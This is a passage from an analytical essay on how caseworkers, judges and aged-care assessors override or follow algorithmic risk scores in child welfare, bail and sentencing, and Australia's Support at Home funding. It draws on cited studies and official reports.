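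This is the best evidence in these studies that reviewers corrected factual errors. The fault changed the displayed scores but gave staff no reason to change what they cared about, so a difference in values can't easily explain why they treated two families with the same displayed score differently. They were also able to improve on the score because they still had the original records and had worked without a score before.

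The screeners may not have noticed that anything was wrong, however, since a screener who read the file and ignored the score would produce the same pattern. Some staff clearly did pay attention to the score, since the share of reports meeting the high-risk rule that were investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards.

Staff screened out 29% of those reports even though the model was working properly and rated them high risk, so the fault can't explain these decisions. A screener might have learned something reassuring on the telephone or known of a recent investigation. Or she might have thought that the risk was real but did not justify sending an investigator. De-Arteaga and colleagues recorded what staff decided, and those records don't show which kind of reason applied. The cases that social workers opened are not a neutral check either, because opening a case is another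 judgment by the same agency.

Staff influenced who was investigated more than how many investigations took place. The share of reports investigated was around 45% both before and after the launch, probably because the department investigates as many as it has staff for. As with the benefit reviews in Britain, the budget may have influenced the threshold more than anyone's view of the harms did.

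### A smaller racial gap

Cheng and colleagues used two years of Allegheny data, starting in August 2016, to compare the actual screening decisions with those the score alone would have produced. With the score alone deciding, the share of Black children whom the county investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

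The 20-point gap never existed in practice, because staff make the final decisions, and the county's managers say they do not use the tool to fully automate them. Critics worry that the county might one day do so to save money. The gap could then grow even wider. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) shows that relative gaps between groups can grow without limit when an agency serves people strictly in ranked order and its resources shrink.

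Whether the smaller gap was a correction depends on why the score differed between the groups. If the tool overstated the danger to Black children, for example because public databases hold more records on poor families, then staff who discounted the score were correcting a factual error. If Black children really faced more danger on average, some of the gap would have been warranted, and closing it could have left children at risk. Cheng and colleagues accept that higher need can justify a higher investigation rate. Human discretion also does not always narrow such gaps. In Kentucky, judges' departures from a bail score widened them.

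In an interview, one worker said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today", according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post with the same title as the paper. She may have meant that an old sentence doesn't predict harm, a claim that the tool's developers could test and that might be false. Or she may have meant that a parent who has served his time should not remain under suspicion, even if his record has some predictive value. Data could not refute that view. The tool conflicts with it in practice, because one of its variables records whether anyone in the household has *ever* been in the county jail.

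Other screeners disregarded a high score when they thought it mainly reflected poverty. Here too, they could have believed that the records were biased or that it was unfair to hold poverty against a family, and one person could easily believe both.

### What the workers thought they were deciding

The tool predicts the outcomes it was trained to predict more accurately than the staff do. Cheng and colleagues say this is a poor test of the staff, because the staff were trying to achieve something else. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied Allegheny's workers more closely in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They found that how far workers relied on the score depended partly on what they knew about families that the model did not have, their opinions of its abilities and their own, pressure from the organisation, and their awareness that the tool's target differed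 from their own objective.

That last finding is the clearest sign in the Allegheny research that some overrides reflected different goals. A screener who wants to know whether a child is safe tonight may find little use in the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. She could accept both the county's cost ratio and the prediction's accuracy, yet still override the score because it doesn't measure immediate safety.

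The interviews show that workers had this reason to override scores, but not how many overrides it caused. Workers also had to guess at much of what the tool was doing. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), the county had told them little about it, and they made a game of predicting scores to learn how it behaved. Someone who has to guess what is in a score can easily mistake a factual disagreement for a difference of purpose, or the reverse.

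### Arguments recorded in Colorado

Recording workers as they make decisions avoids relying on their memory of their reasons. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, at which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. Some of the same developers had built the county's tool, which also gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. The county randomly assigned which teams could see the score. Those teams discussed each report first, then looked at the score and made a final decision.

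The caseworkers found mid-range scores unhelpful. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me" and added that she didn't know what it meant. When a score matched their decision, they took it as confirmation, and the researchers never heard anyone criticise such a score. When it differed, they looked for faults in the tool. They said it relied too much on history, gave too much weight to alcohol, or didn't account for the present situation. They changed their decision after seeing the score in only two cases, both times towards investigation.

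Many of the caseworkers' objections were factual, and some were clearly valid. The tool did not use the current report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. But the caseworkers also blamed scores on parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use either. And they did not report errors in scores they agreed with, though they should sometimes have found some if they were only correcting mistakes. This suggests that some of the factual objections were justifications for decisions they had already made, for whatever reason.

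The researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few reports, and given its standard error, a score ten points higher could still raise the odds of investigation by up to about 80%. The result is still surprising, because caseworkers and a model assessing the same danger from similar facts should tend to agree even when nobody looks at the score. The caseworkers were probably using different facts, a different idea of what matters, or both.

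The teams in these meetings also missed a chance to state a value weight. Beside each score, the screen displayed the predicted rate of removal, which was below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20. A team could have chosen the rate at which an investigation becomes worthwhile. If removal is the outcome to catch, a threshold of 5% implies that one missed case is as bad as 19 needless investigations, while a threshold of 35% implies that it is as bad as fewer than two. The caseworkers discussed only the score. They might well have objected that removal was the wrong outcome to use, but that objection would at least have made the target explicit.

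The two counties are hard to compare directly. In Allegheny, a high score changed the default and brought in a supervisor, while in Douglas County the score required no action. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching.

### The county's defence

Allegheny County's main answer to its critics is that the tool is accurate. Its Department of Human Services commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the department agreed with them that failing to use the most accurate measure of risk would also raise ethical problems. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the developers have given a similar defence for using disability-related data.

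This argument deserves some weight because the decisions staff made without a score were not a safe standard. Grimon and Mills calculate that most first-time confirmed victims of maltreatment in California between 2014 and 2019 had been named in an earlier report that nobody investigated. An evaluation that Allegheny commissioned found that the tool made decisions more accurate for the children whom staff screened in, but possibly slightly less accurate for those they screened out.

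Accuracy is a weaker justification for using particular kinds of records. When Gerchick and colleagues removed the behavioural health data, which can reveal a disability, the AUC fell by less than 0.01. Yet among people whose other details were identical, those linked to an alleged perpetrator with a behavioural health record scored up to three points higher. The auditors asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none by the time they published.

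More recent evidence suggests that showing a score can change outcomes. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a score alongside the usual records. With the score, more of the highest-risk children went into foster care or received services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Whether the score made things better overall still depends on how bad it is to take a child from her parents, which a count of later reports doesn't measure.

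Allegheny County DHS describes the tool as still in use and says it has helped other places that are considering one. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an online article without a named author, claims that a federal disability inquiry has been open since 2022 and had produced no public findings by July 2026. It also describes a new $6 million federal programme to help child-welfare agencies try out predictive tools, including ones that generate risk scores.

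## Courts: judges who weigh youth and risk differently from the score

The child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania and Colorado often had aims of their own, but nobody had authorised them to set the agency's priorities. Judges have more authority. Many American courts give judges a risk score for bail and sentencing decisions, and the law lets them reach a different conclusion. At sentencing they may also weigh things the score leaves out, such as how much blame a young offender deserves.

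Youth is especially hard to weigh because it can count both for and against leniency. Sawyer (2018), in *Breaking open the “black box”*, asks readers to imagine sentencing a 19-year-old woman whose friends talked her into stealing a car. Her developing brain and her friends' strong influence on her are reasons for leniency. But young people are also more likely to commit crimes, which might be a reason for a longer sentence or closer supervision. A judge who sees only the words "high risk" can't tell how much of the risk comes from the woman's age.

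### Scores and the local matrix

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk tool for people awaiting trial. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal record to predict three outcomes, according to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the initiative that supports courts using the tool.

| Outcome before trial | Facts used | Result | Does age count? |
|---|---|---|---|
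| Missing a court hearing | 4 | Score from 1 to 6 | No |
| New arrest | 7 | Score from 1 to 6 | Yes |
| New arrest for violence | 5 | Flag or no flag | Only if the current charge is violent and the person is 20 or younger |

Each fact adds points according to how strongly it is associated with the outcome. The scores are therefore mostly factual premises, although choosing the outcomes involved some value judgments, such as counting an arrest whether or not the person turns out to be guilty.

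Each place that uses the PSA writes its own matrix, a grid that matches pairs of scores to levels of supervision, because the scores alone don't specify what a judge should do. Most of the value weights enter when people fill in this grid. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* recommends that a team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, victim services staff and others do this, and that each box contain what local stakeholders "typically want" for people with those scores.

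The grid in the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* has five levels. Everyone with the top score for missing court goes to level 5, whatever their score for a new arrest. A violence flag moves a person up by one level. Another city could use the same predictions but put people with the top score for missing court at level 3 and move people with a violence flag up by two levels.

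The team doesn't have to say how many people it would supervise needlessly to prevent one missed hearing. When a place first adopts the PSA, the team can't work this out from its own matrix either, because it doesn't yet know the local failure rates. Suppose monthly check-ins start at a score of 3. If 25% of the people with that score go on to fail, the threshold formula implies a weight of three needlessly supervised people to one missed hearing. If 40% fail, the weight is 1.5 to one. The team has therefore chosen a weight that it can't know until local data come in. APPR advises teams to check the local rates and adjust the matrix.

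Some value judgments are easier to see. A person with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent offence gets a very low score, so many places add guidance that assigns such people a higher level of supervision. APPR calls this a policy decision. The team writing the guidance may doubt the prediction, or it may accept that the risk is small but think the possible harm is serious enough to justify supervision.

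Judges can also help choose the weights. In New Orleans, judicial officers and local stakeholders developed the matrix, according to the Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024), and judges remain free to depart from it.

### Philadelphia puts a number on it

In 2005 Philadelphia's probation department asked researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of the people it supervised would commit murder. Its officers typically supervised 150 to 200 people each, and the department wanted to concentrate its help and surveillance on the most dangerous. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) predicted who would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years.

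Only about 1 in 100 people went on to kill, so a model that classified everyone as harmless would have been right 99% of the time but useless. The researchers asked the officials how much worse it was to miss a future killer than to flag a harmless person. The officials considered missing a killer very serious, but false alarms did not especially trouble them because the extra services might be a good idea anyway. When pressed for a number, they broadly agreed on a ratio of 10:1.

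The ratio was approximate. The researchers tried ratios from 7:1 to 12:1, and the results did not change enough for anyone involved to express misgivings. In a test on more than 33,000 cases not used to build it, the model flagged 2,340 people, of whom 147 were later charged, and missed 198 others who were also charged.

It is less clear that this model followed a 10:1 ratio. Berk and colleagues checked by dividing all the false alarms by all the misses, which gave 9.5 in the data used to build it. The threshold formula needs a different quantity, the number of false alarms the department accepts to catch one more person. In the test there were about 15 false alarms for every person correctly flagged. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10, the model's errors cost 2,193 + 1,980 = 4,173, while flagging nobody would have cost 3,450. By this measure, officials who really meant 10:1 should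 have preferred to have no model. (Even this is generous to the model, since it assumes that closer supervision would have prevented all 147 crimes.)

The officials found the results very promising, so they may have cared more about missed killers than the ratio they gave would suggest. Or they may have meant 10:1 as the mix of errors they would accept. It is hard to get an official to state a ratio, but someone also has to check that she and the statistician mean the same thing by it.

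The department later adopted a broader tool, which Nancy Ritter described in an article for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. This time officials set the ratio at 2.6:1, which is not comparable with the earlier figure because the new target also included aggravated assault, rape and arson. After weeks of examining caseloads and staffing, they also decided that roughly 15% of people should count as high-risk. As in the British benefit reviews, a limit on numbers fixes the threshold whatever the stated ratio. Geoffrey Barnes, who helped develop the tool, said that balancing the errors was "not the job of the team's statisticians", because the agency's leaders have to live with the consequences.

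Age was the strongest predictor in the murder model. Without useful information on age, the model missed 69% of future killers, up from 57%. People in their late teens and early twenties were about twice as likely to face a charge as people over 30. A court that wants accurate predictions has a good reason to use age, even if its judges regard youth as a reason for mercy.

### Leniency for the young in Virginia

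Virginia gives judges a risk score for some of the people they sentence for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores. The 2019 version of the paper reported longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores, but detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

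Part of the explanation is that judges systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk of reoffending. The Washington Informer reported that Stevenson and Doleac attributed this to a long-standing practice of treating youth as a mitigating factor, rather than to mistaken predictions. They concluded that this leniency would limit the benefits of risk assessment because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending.

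An invented example shows how the benefit disappears. A court can keep 50 of 100 offenders out of prison. Half are older, with a 20% chance of reoffending, and half are young, with a 40% chance. If the judge follows the score, she spares the 50 older people, and 10 of them are expected to reoffend. If she instead spares 20 young people in place of 20 of the older ones, the expected number rises by four, to 14. If all prison terms are equally bad, she has made a mistake. But if she thinks prison is worse for a young person than for an older one, and the difference is at least a fifth of the harm of one person reoffending, her decision is consistent with her values.

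A difference in values explains the Virginia pattern better than it explains most overrides in child welfare. The judge and the score both use the defendant's age, so she isn't acting on a fact the score lacks. She might doubt that young people are riskier, but she has just seen a score that rates them that way. Stevenson and Doleac are rightly cautious, describing the departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". Leniency is only one reason for the disappointing results. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time, and even under ideal conditions, risk predictions explain only a tiny part of why some people reoffend and others don't.

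A sentencing judge is entitled to consider how much blame a young person deserves, so these overrides are not a failure of oversight as a caseworker's private policy would be. But that authority has limits. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to risk tools, cites research finding that Kentucky bail judges widened racial gaps by ignoring recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. It also cites research finding that Virginia's judges differed widely in whether and how they followed the scores, so a 19-year-old there may get leniency from one judge but not from another.

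### Sixty-two judges and an algorithm

Bail is a better setting for measuring the quality of judges' overrides, because the law gives bail judges a narrower task. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had its own risk tool, not the PSA. Judges there must release most defendants while minimising misconduct, defined as a missed hearing or a new arrest before the case ends.

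The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release someone and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so to judge the results, the researchers relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random within each shift. All the judges saw similar defendants on average, but some released many more of them than others. The researchers could estimate how often everyone below a given risk score would have offended or missed court by following how misconduct changed as release rates rose towards 100%.

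Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Almost 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers report the same 90% and 10% in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

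The estimates are too imprecise to identify reliably which judges belong to the better group, but as a group the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they placed more importance on mental health, drug problems and money, while the other judges placed more on demographic factors such as race.

### What "did worse" assumes

Holding the release rate fixed removes one value weight from the comparison. If the algorithm's designers would release 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80, the researchers compare her 80 with the 80 the algorithm ranks as safest. If she agrees with the ranking and just releases fewer people, the two groups are the same people and have the same misconduct rate. She isn't marked down for thinking that misconduct is worse, relative to detention, than the designers do.

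The comparison still depends on which kinds of misconduct count. If 18 of the people a judge releases miss a hearing, while the algorithm's choices lead to ten missed hearings and four violent arrests, her misconduct rate is higher even though many people would prefer her result. Angelova and colleagues tested this possibility and found similar results when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each type by its cost to society. This makes it unlikely that the judges were simply guarding against a different kind of misconduct.

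The comparison also treats every detention as equally bad. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants, a 19-year-old with a 30% chance of misconduct or a 45-year-old with a 20% chance. Releasing the 19-year-old instead of the 45-year-old adds 0.1 expected incidents. If she thinks jail is twice as bad for the 19-year-old, she should release him unless one incident is more than ten times as bad as jailing the 45-year-old. The study would count her choice as an error because it adds expected misconduct at the same release rate.

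Angelova and colleagues found similar results within age groups, so leniency towards the young probably doesn't explain the judges' poor record. A judge might still favour some people within an age group for other reasons, such as the defendant having children to look after. But in this city the law tells bail judges to consider such facts only if they affect the risk of misconduct, so "did worse" means worse at the task the law had set. Applying the 90% figure to Virginia would be a mistake because, as the researchers point out, sentencing judges may pursue several aims at once.

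Some of the judges' behaviour is also hard to defend on any values. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain *other* people with low scores. In another paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before they stood for re-election, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, and an approaching election doesn't make a defendant's liberty less valuable.

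A judge may consider how a mistake would affect her personally. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not others. A recommendation for leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apart from any effect of the prediction. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. If so, a recommendation can change decisions without changing a judge's view of the risks or of the harm done by jail.

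### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA itself. The judge chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. Researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the PSA scores and a local formula's recommendation based on them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analysed preliminary data and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The recommendations also appeared needlessly severe unless the county considered misconduct very harmful.

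In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when she had not seen it and 75.5% when she had. About 25% of people in each group got cash bail, and her error rate did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers also compared the judge with the recommendations alone. This time they made the value weight explicit, calculating which ratios would favour the judge rather than assuming that a needless cash bail is as bad as a missed case of misconduct. For missed hearings, she was better if a needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent arrests, she was better if it was at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent arrest. Someone who would accept two needless cash bails to prevent one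 violent arrest (a ratio of 0.5) should prefer the judge. For someone who would accept four (0.25), the data are inconclusive. The recommendations were not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

The two studies measure different things, so this result need not contradict the finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm. In cases the judge decided without the PSA, she demanded cash bail from 25% of people, while the PSA would have recommended it for 36%. The recommendations produced more needless cash bail at least partly because the local formula had a lower threshold for cash bail than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed. A judge can be worse than a score at ranking people by risk and still make better decisions than a harsh formula would. Dane County could raise the threshold in its formula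 without changing the scores.

The results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Still, the results fit the wider evidence. Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. APPR's current guidance also leaves cash bail out of the matrix, because good studies have not shown that it improves court attendance or safety.

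Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source language model now several generations old, and it too was harsher than the judge. They instructed it to demand cash bail if the risk of misconduct was "too high" and to release the person if the risk of unnecessary jail was "too high". A newer model might predict better, but those instructions would still leave the relative weight of misconduct and unnecessary jail up to the model.

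### The case for consistency

Barnes, who helped build Philadelphia's later tool, defended it as fair as well as accurate. A person may dislike being on high-risk probation, he said, but "you at least know that the decision was made the same way for everybody". Two people with the same record should not get different treatment because one judge has just heard a shocking case or is about to face an election. Critics can also challenge a written rule, and a court can change it for everyone at once, which it cannot do with the private weights of 62 judges.

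Defenders of judicial discretion usually argue that justice should be individual. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives further reasons to keep it, including the legitimacy of a human decision and the need to correct bad data or allow for unusual facts. These are good reasons for letting judges override a score. But the paper also cites research on bail in the UK which found that simple decision trees with a few cues could accurately reproduce judges' decisions. If so, judges using their discretion may often be following a simple rule that no one has written down.

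Consistency doesn't settle how youth should count, though. If a 19-year-old deserves leniency, a rule that treats youth only as a risk will be wrong about every 19-year-old in the same way. A bail court could address this in its matrix. New Orleans moves people up one level for a violence flag, and a local team could move people under 21 down one level if state law allowed it. The prediction would stay as accurate, and leniency would no longer depend on which courtroom heard the case. At sentencing, a legislature or sentencing commission could write a similar adjustment into its guidelines.

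Judges would still need to override the rule for facts it doesn't cover, such as a new job or a mistake in someone's record. APPR advises courts to limit the kinds of exception they allow, so that exceptions don't become routine. A judge who thought a one-level adjustment was too small for a 19-year-old could argue for two levels when the team next reviewed the matrix. Polish caseworkers had no way to argue for such a change to the ministry's formula.

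## Aged care in Australia: assessors forbidden to override

In Australia, the people who assess older applicants for home care lost the power to override the software's decisions just before a new system began on 1 November 2025. An assessor who thinks the software has put someone at the wrong funding level must accept it. American judges, by contrast, can reject a risk score, and Polish caseworkers could change a profile, though they seldom did. Australian families and assessors have complained since the change, and many politicians want to restore the override. They have argued mostly about individuals who got the wrong result. Fewer have asked how much care the government should buy for a given degree of frailty, a question an assessor could not settle even with the power to override.

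### From the interview to a budget

The Support at Home program pays for help such as cleaning, preparing food and personal care, so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The questionnaire includes 11 standard, clinically validated tests of things like mobility and memory, and the assessor uses those that suit the applicant. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, a French news article, reports that two algorithms then process the answers. One sets the level of funding, and the other sets the applicant's priority in the queue.

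Internal papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) describe a funding algorithm with three layers. It scores what the person can do, then how well current help meets their needs, and then "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than those of people with similar abilities. It then assigns the person to one of eight levels, to a separate program for people who need less, or to no ongoing home support. The budgets below, in Australian dollars, come from the department's *Support at Home program* (2026) and took effect on 1 July 2026.

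| Level | Annual budget | Increase over the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,010 | – |
| 2 | $16,451 | $5,441 |
| 3 | $22,537 | $6,085 |
| 4 | $30,469 | $7,932 |
| 5 | $40,730 | $10,261 |
| 6 | $49,365 | $8,636 |
| 7 | $59,660 | $10,295 |
| 8 | $80,137 | $20,477 |

Eight levels need seven cut-offs, and each cut-off implies a ratio between the harm of giving someone too little and the harm of giving them too much. Suppose a woman's answers suggest a 40% chance that she needs level 5 and a 60% chance that level 4 is enough. If giving her too little is twice as bad as giving her $10,261 she doesn't need, she should get level 5 when the chance that she needs it is above one in three, as it is here. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and she should get level 4. An assessor who sees only "level 4" can't tell which ratio the designers had in mind, or whether they had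 one.

### What an expert's estimate contains

The best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, record the services they receive and see which services led to good results. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, an analysis from April 2026, found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated from each person's answers how much support they would need. The target variable was therefore an expert's opinion of need, not a measured outcome such as a fall or a move to a nursing home.

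An opinion of this kind contains a value judgment as well as a prediction. Suppose a man can't wash without help. Two nurses agree about his condition and the danger of trying to wash alone, but one thinks he should have a shower every day and the other thinks three a week are enough. At an invented price of $80 a visit, daily help costs $29,200 a year, which requires a level 4 budget, while three visits a week cost $12,480 and fit within level 2. No mobility test could show which nurse is right. If the designers average the two estimates, they will build a compromise between two standards of living into the algorithm without either nurse having to justify her standard.

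Measuring outcomes could have shown whether daily help prevents falls or keeps people at home longer, but not how much a daily shower is worth when the same money could pay for somebody else's meals.

The *Hindustan Times* analysis also argues that the errors of the 11 instruments compound. If each were right 95% of the time and the funding level depended on all of them being right, only 57% of levels would be correct. That is a worst case, because assessors use only some of the instruments for each person, and many errors would not move anyone across a cut-off. The analysis raises a more worrying possibility, that the algorithm systematically gives people less than experts would. Unlike random errors, these errors would not partly cancel out across thousands of people.

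The data behind the tool had gaps too. The department tested the questions on 22,002 people in a trial that began in April 2023, and a consultancy, Taylor Fry, reviewed the results. Fewer than 3% of people completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for using them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial. Taylor Fry mainly judged whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside funding assessments. It called the option of leaving the final funding decision to a person "an important consideration", but did not examine whether the system was good enough to do without one.

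### How the override disappeared

Assessors and some of the tool's designers had expected that assessors could apply their clinical judgment to the algorithm's results, according to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group, said she felt "fury" that the tool had become a prescriptive algorithm.

The department's papers show that officials were still working on the question in the last weeks before the launch. Under the new Aged Care Act, a person called an assessment delegate approves each applicant's funding level but has to follow criteria in the rules. On 14 October 2025, officials circulated notes on what this meant for overrides. Over the next week they discussed scenarios, and one official warned that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". The department blacked out the legal advice before it released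 the papers, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

On 31 October the department issued a new version of the assessors' manual, which stopped assessors from changing someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. They could still override the result to recommend a nursing home or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. *HelloCare* says the department removed the power without any announcement. There seems to have been no public announcement, but officials had prepared an email to staff and talking points for calls to the organisations that employ assessors.

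The override function stayed in the software and prompts the assessor for a reason. The department said it would monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the assessors' employers, but promised to be "supportive and educational" at first.

The department told assessors that the change rested on "clear legal guidance", because section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 prescribes the criteria for each level and allows no exceptions. If so, assessors who changed a level would have been acting unlawfully. But the rules were new and the government could have written exceptions into them, so the legal argument does not settle whether assessors should have been able to override the algorithm.

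### The case for consistency

The department's main argument for the algorithm, that people with similar characteristics and needs should get the same funding, is a good one. An assessor meets one applicant at a time and naturally wants to help, but she doesn't meet the people who will wait longer if the money runs out. If a generous assessor can add $10,261 a year by moving someone from level 4 to level 5, the person's care depends partly on which assessor they get. Human judgment did not set a high standard before the algorithm, either. The Council of Elders (2026), which advises the government, noted that problems of equity were prevalent under the earlier arrangements.

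However, an algorithm gives consistent results only if assessors give it consistent answers. The same council reported in February that uneven training was leading to differing assessments. If one assessor records that a man can shower alone with a grab rail and another records that he needs supervision, the algorithm will score him differently. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), reports that the department awarded $1.5 billion in contracts to the organisations that do the assessments. The Ombudsman later found that the department had failed to enforce the quality checks in those contracts or verify that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications.

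The ban may also encourage assessors to change their answers. Polish caseworkers could get the profile they wanted this way, and an Australian assessor who knows the questionnaire well could do the same. Since June 2026, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) has explained how a delegate can send the IAT back to the assessor for amendment, which makes honest mistakes easier to correct. But if every answer is correct and the level still seems too low, the assessor can raise it only by recording a false answer, which would also spoil the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

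Applying the same rule to everyone can be unfair if the rule was built on too little evidence about some of them. In its briefing notes, the department said that assessors would not be able to override the outcome for First Nations people, but should consider using culturally appropriate instruments. One such instrument, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, was among the cognition tests that assessors hardly used in the first half of the 2023 trial.

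### What people's requests for review show

An applicant who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. According to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by opposition politician David Batt, officials told the Senate that they had received 989 such requests in the five months from 1 November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The monthly average rose from about 14 to about 198.

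In March 2026 the minister insisted that complaints were minimal, Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) reported. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if they kept up that pace, only about 1% of the people assessed asked for a review. But this is weak evidence that the other 99% got the right level, because applicants often don't know how the scoring led to their result, and many would find an appeal stressful.

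The Aged Care Guide reported around mid-2026 that the department had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn another 215 requests for review, and 102 had no legal standing. So 59% of the 224 requests decided on the merits succeeded. This is a high share, though people with strong cases are probably more likely to ask for a review and see it through.

The figures don't show how many of the 132 successful reviews were due to a fault in the algorithm. The rules determine each level from the answers, so a reviewer may often have changed the result by correcting an answer. In those cases, the remedy would be a more careful assessment rather than an override.

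### The Ombudsman's report

On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the system. He concluded that the department had administered it unreasonably. He said a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He also said the department did not, and perhaps still does not, understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. If he is right, the ban on overrides may have resulted from how officials drafted and read the rules, without anyone considering whether assessors should have the final say.

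Anderson assessed the department against the lessons of Robodebt, an earlier automated system that wrongly claimed debts from people on welfare. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* explains that a Royal Commission recommended in 2023 a body with the power to audit such systems. The Commission also recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Anderson found that the department had complied with neither recommendation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

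Anderson, the Ombudsman, called the IAT a "technological black box". A year earlier, in one of the released emails, an official had written that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official added that the rules set out the first two layers but omitted the regression equations for the third, the compounding factors. A regression equation multiplies each factor by a number and adds up the results, so those numbers determine how much each complication adds to a person's estimated need. Both men's descriptions were right in a sense, because even a simple formula is a black box to people who can't see it. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

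The department defended its preparation by citing the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. He found no meaningful consultation on the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a *Guardian* report. This helps explain why critics could say that nobody had trialled the algorithm while the department pointed to a trial with 22,002 people. That trial tested the questions and collected data but could not show how the 2025 algorithm would work once its results were binding.

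The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. MND Australia, a charity that supports people with motor neurone disease, had warned in April that an inquiry into complaints could miss the algorithm itself (*Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm*, 2026). One complaint in the Ombudsman's report came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological illness, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. Her case shows how a wrong priority can affect someone whose condition is getting worse, but not how many others are in her position.

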